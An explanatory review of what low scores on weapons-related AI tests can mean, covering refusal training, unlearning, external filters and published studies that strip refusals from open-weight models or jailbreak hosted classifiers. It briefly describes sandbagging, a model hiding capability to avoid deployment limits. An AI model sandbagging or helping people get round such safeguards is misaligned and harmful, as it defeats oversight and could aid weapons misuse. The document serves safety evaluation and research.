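# Low scores on weapons-related knowledge in AI models: missing knowledge or removable safeguards

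## What a low score on a weapons-related test can mean

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous amounts of text. Some of that text is relevant to biological, chemical or cyber weapons, so developers, governments and academic researchers test how much of it a model has learned. The results help developers decide whether to release a model and with what restrictions.

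A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, which shows that the model has at least some of the knowledge. A model that scores low may never have learned the material, or it may have learned it but have a safeguard that prevents it from answering, such as training that makes it decline or separate software that blocks the reply. Anyone who gets around the safeguard can then get that knowledge from the model.

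The ambiguity affects release decisions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Such a model may well score low on a weapons-related test while its safeguards are on.

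### From training data to a running service

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that it uses to predict what comes next in a piece of text. Training sets these numbers. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions across trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes from several earlier studies that models get most of their core knowledge during pretraining, and adds that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it. This gives developers a reason to use data filtering, which removes chosen material from the training data before the model learns from it.

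A freshly pretrained model continues text. Developers turn it into a useful assistant by fine-tuning, which is further training on a far smaller set of examples and ratings. They can also add two safeguards at this stage. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests, and unlearning changes the model so that it no longer shows selected knowledge. Both modify weights that already hold what the model learned in pretraining.

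At deployment, a developer can keep the weights and offer the model only through its own service (a hosted model), or publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and alter them (an open-weight model). The developer of a hosted model can add an external filter, which is separate software that checks the model's inputs or outputs and can block them. The developer can also vet customers, watch for misuse and withdraw a bad release. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, when outside evaluators found that it flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month by Casper and colleagues' count. An external filter is also effectively useless once the weights are published, because a user who runs the model can easily switch the filter off.

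Researchers group these safeguards in different ways. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), a study of models trained on protein sequences, separates preventing a capability from developing, removing it after pretraining, and restricting access to a capability that already exists. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) groups data filtering with unlearning because both aim to limit what a model is capable of, and lists refusal training, external controls and restrictions on who may use the model as three other kinds. The protein study's division is more helpful for interpreting a low score, because filtering and unlearning can leave very different things in the weights even if they have the same aim.

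### Six causes of a low score

The simplest cause of a low score is that the model never learned the material. The model may have been too small to retain it, or its training data may have contained too little of it, by accident or because the developer filtered it out. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls safeguards of this type "uniquely durable" because a downstream user cannot reactivate a capability the model never had. That is true, but someone can still teach the model the material or supply the documents while it is running. Either way, that person must first have the material, and getting it is usually harder than removing a safeguard.

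A model may also have learned the material and then lost the ability to use it through unlearning. Researchers disagree about whether unlearning destroys the knowledge or leaves most of it in the weights in a form that ordinary questions no longer bring out.

A model can score low because it refuses to share what it knows. *LJ-Bench* (2026), a test built around crimes under US law, reports low harmfulness scores for Gemma-2B, a small open-weight model from Google. These scores could have meant good safety training or a weak model. Its refusal rate was between 62.9% and 92.4%, depending on the method used to get past the safeguards. When the safeguards failed, its answers were structured and about as specific as those of larger models. Refusal therefore explains most of the low score, but the analysis does not show how much the model knew, because a specific answer can still be wrong.

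An external filter can lower the score by blocking replies. It doesn't change the weights, so the model keeps its knowledge and any tendency it had to answer. The score therefore describes the whole service, and it no longer applies if the weights leak or the developer later publishes them.

A model can score low because the test is flawed, however much or little the model knows. Scoring software may fail to recognise a correct answer in an unexpected format, or the wording of the prompt may suit one model and not another. An evaluator may put little effort into elicitation, the work of getting a model's best performance. The test may also be too narrow. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) complain in *The WMDP Benchmark* that many private evaluations cover only a few specific routes to harm, so a poor result on them is little evidence about the other routes.

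The remaining possibility is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes the relevant form, in which a model hides a capability to avoid restrictions on its deployment. The capability is then fully intact, but underperformance is hard for a tester to identify because it is relative to the model's true ability, which *Propensities Please* (2026) points out may be unknown.

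These causes can combine. A hosted model might be trained on filtered data, trained to refuse harmful requests, and run behind an external filter. A low score on the finished product reflects the combined effect of all three and doesn't show how far the score would rise if one of them failed.

### Knowledge, willingness and practical ability

Writers on weapons-related tests often confuse knowledge, willingness and practical ability. Knowledge is the information a model holds and can use to answer a question. Willingness is how readily the model answers harmful requests, and researchers usually measure it as a compliance rate, the share of those requests that the model answers instead of refusing. Practical ability is whether a person with access to the model could cause harm, given the materials, equipment, skill and time that the task also demands.

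Dombrowski and colleagues measure a model's knowledge and its compliance separately and multiply them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 80% of knowledge questions correctly but complies with only 5% of harmful requests. The product is 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04. If someone removes the refusal training and compliance rises to 90%, the product becomes 0.72, although the model has learned nothing new. They call the increase of 0.68 the safety gap, meaning the difference in usable dangerous capability between the model with and without its safeguards.

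They would have preferred a more direct measure, with realistic dangerous requests and expert answers to compare against. They knew of no such test, and publishing one could be a security risk. They acknowledge that their substitute, which multiplies accuracy on harmless questions by compliance with harmful ones, overstates the danger if a model is less accurate on the harmful ones.

Test scores are an even weaker measure of practical ability. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a high score may lack the reasoning needed to combine its knowledge in the right order. They also respond to the common objection that the real obstacle to a biological weapon is getting materials and equipment, not information. They argue that laboratory automation and outsourcing may lower those barriers, that some kinds of knowledge help people get around them, and that knowledge of worse threats raises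 the expected damage even if the barriers remain. These are reasons to care about knowledge, but they are not evidence that knowledge is what would-be attackers lack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is hard to assess how much material barriers still constrain them.

A high score is weak evidence of practical ability, but a low score can be stronger evidence against it, because a model that truly lacks a piece of information cannot supply it from memory. This holds only if missing knowledge is the reason for the low score.

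### The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark

Much of the public research on the problem uses one test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, made it with the data company Scale AI and a consortium of academic institutions, consultants and industry partners. It came out in March 2024 and consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security.

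The test had 4,157 questions at launch, according to the Center for AI Safety's announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*, with 1,520 on biosecurity, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. In April 2024 the makers removed some cybersecurity questions because they were too long and some biosecurity questions because the knowledge in them had too little potential for harmful use, according to the project notes that Ecosyste.ms, an index of research software, reproduces. The current set has 3,668 questions, the same number as the version that Li and colleagues published at the International Conference on Machine Learning that year, but older writing sometimes gives the launch figure.

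WMDP is a proxy test. It measures knowledge close to a dangerous capability rather than the capability itself, because a public list of questions and answers about how to make a weapon would help someone make one. The question writers therefore looked for knowledge that is a precursor to hazardous knowledge, closely related to it, or one of its components. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The makers removed anything a specialist flagged as sensitive, and lawyers reviewed the set against US export controls.

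Li and colleagues checked whether the public questions are a good proxy for hazardous knowledge by using 122 biosecurity questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Two open-weight models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, scored about as well on these as on the public biosecurity questions, both before and after unlearning. This is decent support for the proxy in biosecurity, but the check used only two models from one period and did not cover chemistry or cybersecurity. It also did not measure practical ability, since the withheld items only tested whether a model could answer questions.

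Li and colleagues intended WMDP both as a measure of hazardous knowledge and as a target for unlearning methods, a use that continues in work such as *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026). They claimed that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use, and this claim runs through much of the later debate. The inference is sensible for an unaltered model that is answering as well as it can, but much less safe once a developer has trained the model to do badly on such questions. Li and colleagues themselves warn that relying on WMDP alone "may yield a false sense of model safety after unlearning".

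The scoring method also affects which causes of a low score are possible. Li and colleagues compare the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D and take the highest as its answer, without having it write a reply. Dombrowski and colleagues do the same because this yields an answer even when the model's most likely response is a refusal. Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, a ready-to-run version in a UK government software collection, instead instructs the model to reply with its chosen letter in a fixed format and then computes accuracy, so a refusal scores zero. The same model could therefore get different scores on identical questions. The difference may be small in practice, since models rarely refuse WMDP's questions, which are mostly worded harmlessly. Refusal is a much more likely explanation for a low score on tests made up of openly dangerous requests.

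### Correcting for guessing

With four options, a model that knows nothing will still get about 25% right. Raw accuracy therefore exaggerates what a weak model knows, and comparisons between models need a correction:

corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (reference accuracy − chance)

The evaluator chooses the reference, which is often the same model without the safeguard. Suppose an unprotected model scores 85% and the protected version scores 40%. Dividing 40 by 85 would suggest that the protected version kept 47% of the performance. The correction subtracts 25 from both scores first, which gives (40 − 25) / (85 − 25) = 15/60, or 25%. On this corrected scale, a test score of 25% becomes 0% and a test score of 85% becomes 100%.

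The corrected score depends heavily on the choice of reference, and also on the chance level. If the unprotected model had scored only 55%, the same 40% would give 15/30, so half of the above-chance performance would have remained. If flaws in the questions let a model without the knowledge score 35%, the corrected score in the first example falls to 5/50, or 10%.

Small differences near zero on the corrected scale mean little. On a test of 400 questions, pure guessing will usually score within about 4 percentage points of 25%, which is about 7 points either side of zero on the corrected scale when the reference is 85%. A score well below chance is more informative, because ignorance alone should not produce it. The corrected score also doesn't measure the share of facts a model knows. A model that can rule out two of the four options on every question and guesses between the others will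 answer about 50% of the questions correctly without being sure of any answer.

Correcting the score also doesn't reveal why it is low. A model may have a corrected score of zero because it was never trained on the material, or because it knows all of it but a safeguard that someone could remove in an afternoon keeps it from showing that knowledge.

How much that matters depends on who is trying. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who rely on tools made by others and don't change the weights themselves; skilled developers with a single powerful machine; professional teams able to retrain a whole model; and well-resourced actors with computing power and expertise comparable to the original developer's. For open-weight models these groups are not really separate, because a professional team can remove a safeguard once and publish the result for everyone else. Casper and colleagues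 go further, arguing that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make removal harder. For each cause of a low score, then, the question is who, if anyone, could undo it, and how much data, computing power and skill they would need.

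## Refusal training and the knowledge it leaves in place

Refusal training is the most familiar safeguard that can lower a model's score, and researchers have undone it many times. Most of the knowledge they recover this way was already in the model's weights.

### How a model learns to refuse

In the simplest form of refusal training, a developer fine-tunes a pretrained model on examples that pair harmful requests with polite refusals. The training algorithm makes each refusal a more probable reply by adjusting the weights to lower −log p(refusal | request), where p is the probability that the model assigns to the refusal. Other examples pair harmless requests with helpful answers, because a model trained only on refusals would soon refuse everything.

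Developers also train models with rewards. The model writes its own replies, a person or another model grades them, and training makes highly graded replies more likely. OpenAI used a variant called deliberative alignment for gpt-oss, its open-weight model family, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). With this method, the model learns the developer's written safety rules and reasons about them before it answers.

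All of these methods score the model on what it writes. If a model has stored a fact about a toxin but declines to state it, the refusal already gets full marks, so changing the weights that hold the fact would not raise its score. Erasing the fact could even lower its score elsewhere, such as on a medical student's legitimate question about the same biology. Fine-tuning also changes the weights in small steps. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) point out in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* that its learning rate, which controls the size of each step, is often 10 to 1,000 times lower than the average rate in pretraining.

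Refusal training should therefore teach a model when to decline and leave intact nearly everything else it had already learned. This expectation is based only on how the training works, so it needs checking against real models.

### The wrapper account

Jain and colleagues are the usual source for the view that fine-tuning leaves old capabilities in place. They describe a capability as a function f that turns an input x into a result f(x). They found that fine-tuning usually applies a slight change g to that result, producing g(f(x)), rather than deleting f or strengthening another capability that the model uses instead. They call g a wrapper, and removing it leaves f working as before.

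Their clearest demonstration uses a small model pretrained mainly to count the letter a in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count the letter b, using strings that always contained exactly one more b than a. The model could get these right by counting the a's and adding one, and that added step is the wrapper. After fine-tuning, the model did badly at counting a's and seemed to have lost the ability. Yet when they deleted between 5 and 15 neurons, it began counting a's correctly again. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, could also still recover the number of a's.

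They also retrained such models on the original task. When pretraining had included plenty of practice with both letters, performance recovered within 100 to 1,000 training iterations. In the least favourable case, recovery took about 3,000 iterations, a modest advantage over the 4,500 needed by a comparison model that had never learned to count a's.

In a further experiment, Jain and colleagues taught models that write short children's stories to include plot twists, then fine-tuned them in several ways to stop. Some of the fine-tuning had little effect, and one model still put a twist in 69% of its stories. In two other models, the rate fell to 12%, the same as in a control model that had seen no twists in pretraining. After 30 iterations of retraining, these two models included twists in 44% and 56% of their stories, compared with 31% for the control. After 300 iterations, the rates were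 81% and 69%, compared with 44% for the control, which caught up by 3,000 iterations. Because retraining can teach a skill from scratch, recovery alone is weak evidence that the capability survived fine-tuning. The evidence for that is that the two models recovered faster than the control learned.

This is good evidence about small models and simple skills. None of the experiments involved refusals or weapons, and writing a plot twist is more a habit of composition than a piece of knowledge. The result also depends on gentle fine-tuning, because at higher learning rates some of the models' internal workings did change. The probe results need caution too, because a probe can find a number that the model never uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, warns that researchers must think carefully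 about what they can conclude from the presence of information in a network. The deleted neurons and the fast relearning are stronger evidence, because in those tests the model performed the task again.

### Before and after removal in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, published the most systematic test on full-sized chatbots in July 2025. Dombrowski and colleagues tested eleven open-weight models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. They measured knowledge with the WMDP questions. To measure compliance, they used one language model to generate 1,111 openly harmful requests and another to judge whether each reply complied.

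They then removed the refusals and repeated all the measurements. One method was a short round of fine-tuning on 51 examples, and the other edited the weights without any training. The table gives the biology results for fine-tuning, the method they applied to every model. The products are calculated from rounded published figures, so their last digit is approximate.

| Model | Accuracy, before → after | Compliance, before → after | Accuracy × compliance, before → after | Safety gap |
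|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57% → 57% | 2% → 58% | 0.01 → 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66% → 67% | 3% → 70% | 0.02 → 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% → 73% | 0% → 73% | 0.00 → 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83% → 82% | 39% → 81% | 0.32 → 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% → 82% | 18% → 78% | 0.15 → 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85% → 85% | 3% → 80% | 0.03 → 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 51% → 45% | 74% → 51% | 0.38 → 0.23 | −0.15 |
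| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67% → 67% | 75% → 79% | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75% → 75% | 43% → 98% | 0.32 → 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 81% → 82% | 20% → 95% | 0.16 → 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 84% → 84% | 21% → 92% | 0.18 → 0.77 | 0.60 |

In ten of the eleven models, fine-tuning raised compliance, often from near zero, and changed accuracy by no more than one percentage point. The exception was the smallest Qwen model, which already complied with most requests and performed worse after fine-tuning. Results in chemistry and cybersecurity were similar, but with lower accuracy.

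The direct edit was usually more effective. It raised biology compliance to between 98% and 100% in every model from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, but it failed on the smallest Qwen model and didn't produce a good version of the 405-billion-parameter Llama. It also left the quality of ordinary answers almost unchanged. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the quality score on harmless trivia fell from 93% to 92%. This fits the wrapper account well, because removing refusal should have done more damage if it were mixed in with everything else the model had learned.

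The accuracy figures do not rule out the possibility that refusal training destroyed some knowledge. Dombrowski and colleagues compared each released model with an altered copy of itself, but not with the model before refusal training. Both copies would lack any knowledge that the training had destroyed, so their scores would still match. The figures do show that a great deal of knowledge survived. The largest Llama model answered 85% of the biology questions correctly, while complying with only 3% of the harmful biology requests.

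The safety gap generally widens as models grow, as Dombrowski and colleagues conclude, but it does not grow steadily. In the Llama family it falls at 70 billion parameters, because both models of that size complied with many more harmful requests in their released form, which leaves less for removal to add. With the direct edit, the 8-billion-parameter model has the largest Llama gap, at about 0.73. In the Qwen family the gap grows partly because the larger models refuse more before removal. The product after removal rises more consistently, from 0.33 to 0.68 across the Llama family. It is also the more important figure for anyone worried about misuse of an open-weight model, since the gap can be small because the released model refuses very little.

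Developers can also remove a model's refusals by accident. Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on safe conversations, as a business might when adapting a model to its own work. After training on 50 such conversations, the 8-billion-parameter Llama complied with 74% of the harmful biology requests, up from 0%. Jain and colleagues had warned that a developer could strip off a safety wrapper while training a model for an unrelated purpose.

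### How much to trust the estimate

The score behind the safety gap is the model's accuracy multiplied by its compliance. If a hypothetical model answers 70% of the knowledge questions correctly, and removing its refusals raises its compliance from 5% to 95%, its score rises from 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035 to 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665.

The formula does not correct for guessing, so a model that knows nothing but always complies would score about 0.25 × 1 = 0.25, which wrongly suggests a moderate danger. Correcting for chance, with a perfect score as the reference, turns 70% into (70 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 60% and lowers the invented model's score after removal from 0.665 to 0.57.

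The correction matters most for weak models. The smallest Llama answered 40% of the chemistry questions correctly and, after fine-tuning, complied with 55% of the harmful chemistry requests. Multiplying the two gives a chemistry score of 0.22, which the correction lowers to 0.11. The largest Llama's score falls only from 0.64 to 0.56. Leaving out the correction therefore makes small models look more dangerous than they are and understates how much the danger grows with size. The largest Llama scores about three times as high as the smallest without the correction and about five times as high with it.

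The formula also assumes that a model's written answers to harmful requests are as accurate as its choices on a multiple-choice test. It probably overestimates the accuracy of written answers, because picking one of four options is easier than writing out a correct answer. If the hypothetical model got only half as many written answers right, its score after the safeguards were removed would be 0.35 × 0.95 = 0.33, about half the original estimate.

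In the trivia tests, fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama on the 51 examples left its multiple-choice accuracy at 73%, but the quality of its written answers to harmless questions fell from 93% to 70%. The safety gap doesn't measure that loss. The drop was smaller in larger models, and was only 5 points for the 405-billion-parameter Llama.

The formula multiplies two averages from different sets of questions. If a model refuses mainly the requests it could answer best and complies with those where it has little to offer, the product overstates the danger of the released model and so understates the gap. The estimate can also be too low because the scoring uses the model's first choice of letter, without the reasoning a modern model would normally do before answering a hard question.

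None of this undermines the main finding, which the accuracy and compliance figures support separately. It does mean that a gap of 0.65 is not a 65% chance of getting a correct and usable answer.

### gpt-oss and later open-weight models

Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 are old models, and their makers did not publish this kind of before-and-after test. OpenAI published one for gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe training the larger gpt-oss model, which has about 117 billion parameters, to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity.

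The released model scored zero on a test of long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat because it refused every question. Human experts score roughly 20%. Wallace and colleagues trained the model until its refusal rate was near 0%, with no loss on a difficult general science test. After further training on biology, and with access to a web browser, the model scored above the expert level.

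It is hard to say how much of that improvement came from knowledge the model already had. The training included specialist biology data, and Wallace and colleagues credit most of the gain in biology to the lost refusals and the browser together, without separating the two. Even so, it is safe to say that the original score of zero did not measure the model's knowledge.

The same model also scored zero on a cybersecurity test in which it had to carry out a long attack on a simulated network without hints, although it never refused the task. Intensive extra training did not raise that score, and it improved results on a set of professional-level hacking puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error. The model failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing time badly and giving up too soon on a promising approach. This zero is much stronger evidence of a missing capability than the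 first, but it is out of date as a guide to open-weight models generally, because their cyber skills have improved a great deal since.

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, which puts their full procedure well beyond a hobbyist. Removing refusals alone takes far less skill and money, as the Llama and Qwen results show. Even the altered gpt-oss fell short of OpenAI's "High" capability threshold in biology, which a model reaches if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI based its case for release partly on that result, which is a sounder basis than a refusal rate because it concerns the model a determined user could end up with.

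Wallace and colleagues compared the altered gpt-oss with three other open-weight models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3. They found that gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the four in biology, often by small margins. But they did not give the other models the same extra training, and they acknowledge that the comparison therefore understates what those models could do in the worst case.

The published figures for 2026 models mostly measure whether the models are willing to answer. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers a Chinese model that was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models in the comparison and less often than other Chinese ones. It refused most of the 30 openly malicious cyber requests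 but none of ten tasks that asked it to develop a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). Refusal training had evidently taught it to recognise malicious wording better than dangerous tasks.

Publicly known methods of bypassing refusals often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. This doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge, because the bypass itself may have degraded the answers. CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it didn't test a version with the refusals removed from the weights. Its biology test also scores compliance and detail but not accuracy, so the report lacks the data needed to calculate a safety gap.

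The safeguards of other 2026 models were easier to bypass. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that attackers with little skill got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards in 98% to 100% of attempts in every high-risk domain tested. These rates measure how often the safeguards failed, not how many of the answers were correct.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a joint evaluation by CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute of Kimi K3, a model whose weights Moonshot AI released on July 27, 2026. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that the model helped with exploit development and offensive operations "without pushback". If a model rarely refuses cyber tasks, refusals can explain very little of a low cyber score, and the evaluator has to look for another cause.

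### What refusal training achieves

Refusal training stops casual misuse. Most people use a model without modifying it, and someone who asks a well-trained model for help with a weapon and gives up after a refusal gets no help. Five of the eleven released models in the FAR.AI study complied with fewer than one in five harmful biology requests, and four of those complied with 3% or fewer. Refusal training can also slow down more persistent users, as GLM-5.2's handling of malicious cyber requests suggests.

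Refusal training provides less protection in open-weight models than the figures suggest because, as Wallace and colleagues note, people have already published "uncensored" versions of many of them. An ordinary user may only need to download one of these versions to get past refusal training.

Refusal training is a much stronger safeguard in a hosted model. Users can't access the weights, so they can't use the removal methods in the FAR.AI study and have to try to get around refusals by how they word their requests. This sometimes works, but the developer can then update the model, as Hadley (2026) observes in *Guardrails Under Test*.

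The protection weakens if the developer also sells fine-tuning, because customers can then change the weights indirectly. Dombrowski and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which researchers removed refusals from GPT-4, a hosted model, by fine-tuning it. A developer that offers this can at least inspect the training data and test the altered model before the customer uses it.

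## External filters compared with refusal training

External filters around a hosted model stop many attacks that get past refusal training. They can also lower a test score, and an evaluator who sees only the final reply may not realise that a filter lowered it.

### One request through a hosted service

Suppose a user asks a hosted model about a dangerous pathogen. An input filter first scores how likely the question is to be harmful. The filter is usually a classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories. If the score exceeds the developer's threshold, the service returns an error or a standard refusal, and the main model never receives the question.

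If the question gets through, the main model may decline to answer because of its refusal training. If it answers, an output filter scores the reply as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. Some output filters read only the reply. Others, which Anthropic calls exchange classifiers, read the reply together with the question, because a reply that looks harmless alone can be harmful as the answer to a particular question.

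Another kind of monitor reads the model's internal activity. As the model writes, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent the text so far. A linear probe turns them into a probability:

p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w and b are values the probe learns from labelled examples, and σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The main model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. The probe leaves the main model's weights unchanged.

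The same request can therefore fail at several points. If the input filter stops it, the result doesn't show whether the model would have refused it or whether the model knew the answer.

### Anthropic's first filters

Anthropic's filters are the best documented. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an input filter and an output filter for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content to block and to allow. A helpful-only model, which has no refusal training, writes example questions and answers for each kind, and software rewords and translates them for variety. Anthropic then fine-tunes language models on these examples to act as filters. If a new threat appears, Anthropic can revise the list and train new filters without changing the main model.

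Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a field. Participants had to get the prototype to answer ten set questions, and an answer counted if its score for detail was at least half that of a helpful-only model's answer. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers that counted for all ten questions, although nine contained them for more than six.

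However, the prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. No company could sell a service like that.

Sharma and colleagues then tried a random tenth of the participants' prompts on several versions of the system. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a helpful-only model and 14% against a model with refusal training. Adding an input filter cut the success rate to 2%, and using both filters cut it to 0.5%.

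The 16% is surprisingly low, since the helpful-only model had no safeguards to get past. Sharma and colleagues think participants changed the meaning of their questions so much to beat the filters that the answers often no longer contained what they wanted. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard worked, and equally weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

A second experiment avoided this problem. Anthropic built a cheaper pair of filters, for chemical weapons only, and tested them with automated attacks, keeping only those that had drawn a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. Refusal training alone blocked 14% of these attacks, and adding the filters raised this to more than 95%. The filters increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, and the increase was more noticeable for questions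 about chemistry. The filters also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

The best figures from these two experiments come from different systems, so combining them would be misleading. People spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, which refused 44% of traffic, while the version with the small increase in refusals faced only automated attacks. A version of this second design that covered all four kinds of weapon refused about 1.74% of traffic, and the participants had not tried to beat it either.

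Sharma and colleagues argue that even an imperfect filter can help a lot, because making a weapon takes many steps. Their most successful participant got detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This assumes that success at each step is independent of the others, which seems optimistic because a method that works on one question will often work on similar ones.

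### The 2026 successor

Attackers eventually beat the older design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts, where a serious failure means getting at least half-detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. Four of the 13 methods worked on every question, and attackers took an average of 27 hours to find them.

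The new system puts a linear probe on every conversation. The probe passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to an exchange classifier, and the service then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's and the classifier's mistakes overlap less than those of two ordinary classifiers, so each catches some of what the other misses. In roughly 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, participants found one serious failure, which took 30 hours to find and did not extend to all eight questions.

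This is encouraging, but one failure is too few for a precise comparison. At the older design's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious failures, with roughly a 12% chance of one or none. The questions, the rewards and the models behind the filters also differed between tests. Expert attackers outside the reward programme had beaten an intermediate version on every question, although it took substantial effort and automated tools.

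The saving in computing is much clearer, as the new system needs only 3.5% of the extra computing that the older one did. In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, ending on January 1, 2026, it flagged 0.05% of requests. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% from 2025, but their retuned copy of the older design refused only 0.073%. The new design has therefore reduced refusals by less than their comparison suggests.

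Bypassing a filter can also make a model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues applied two bypass methods to Claude Opus 4 while it took GPQA Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice science test. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one method and to 49% with the other. After correcting for guessing, the model kept about 15% and 49% of its original performance, respectively. An evaluator who used the first method on a weapons-related test could easily conclude that the model knew very little.

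Anthropic staff wrote both papers and have an interest in showing that the filters work. But they also publish the failures, and outside groups, including the UK and US government testing bodies, attacked various versions of the system.

### Refusal training and filters side by side

| | Refusal training | External filter |
|---|---|---|
| Where it sits | In the model's weights | In software around the model; a probe reads the model's activity but does not alter the weights |
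| Who can remove it | Anyone who has the weights, and sometimes customers who can fine-tune a hosted model | The developer, or whoever else runs the service |
| What the evaluator sees | A reply that declines, or one that is vague or incomplete | An error code, a standard message, or a reply that stops partway |
| Typical errors | Answers a harmful request in unfamiliar wording; declines a harmless one that sounds dangerous | Blocks legitimate work that contains alarming terms; misses a hazard that the wording does not reveal |
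| When the weights are released | Stays in place until someone removes it | Has no effect, because users do not have to run it |

Many tests do not record which safeguard acted. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can carry out security-relevant biological tasks, counts a block by the service and a refusal by the agent as the same thing. Similarly, *BioRefusalAudit* (2026) argues that WMDP, ABC-Bench and two other biology tests cannot distinguish a shallow refusal from a deep one, because they measure what a model produces.

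### One model with two scores

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is the clearest published example of a model's score changing while its knowledge probably stayed the same. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) tested 52 models for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. They ran each prompt ten times. Specialists wrote all the prompts, 398 of which a model should refuse for ordinary users and 144 of which it should answer.

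Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of the dangerous prompts in its first run, in May 2026, and 73.5% in its second, on July 2. Google's service-level filter produced nearly all of the refusals in the second run and none in the first. The model's answers to the harmless prompts hardly changed.

These figures measure willingness to answer, since the test doesn't check whether an answer is correct. If an evaluator had used the same prompts to measure knowledge and marked every refusal as wrong, Gemini could have scored at most 54.5% in May and 26.5% in July. Outsiders cannot check whether Google also changed the weights between the two runs, but the switch to service-level refusals makes a new filter the more likely explanation for the drop.

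By contrast, GPT-5.5's refusal rate on the dangerous prompts fell from 67.2% to 52.3%, and the rate for xAI's Grok 4.20 fell from 80.2% to 68.0%. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at about 95%. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes scores changing "from one day to the next", but the paper compares only two runs, several weeks apart. Its results show that the scores go out of date within weeks, but not how much they vary from day to day.

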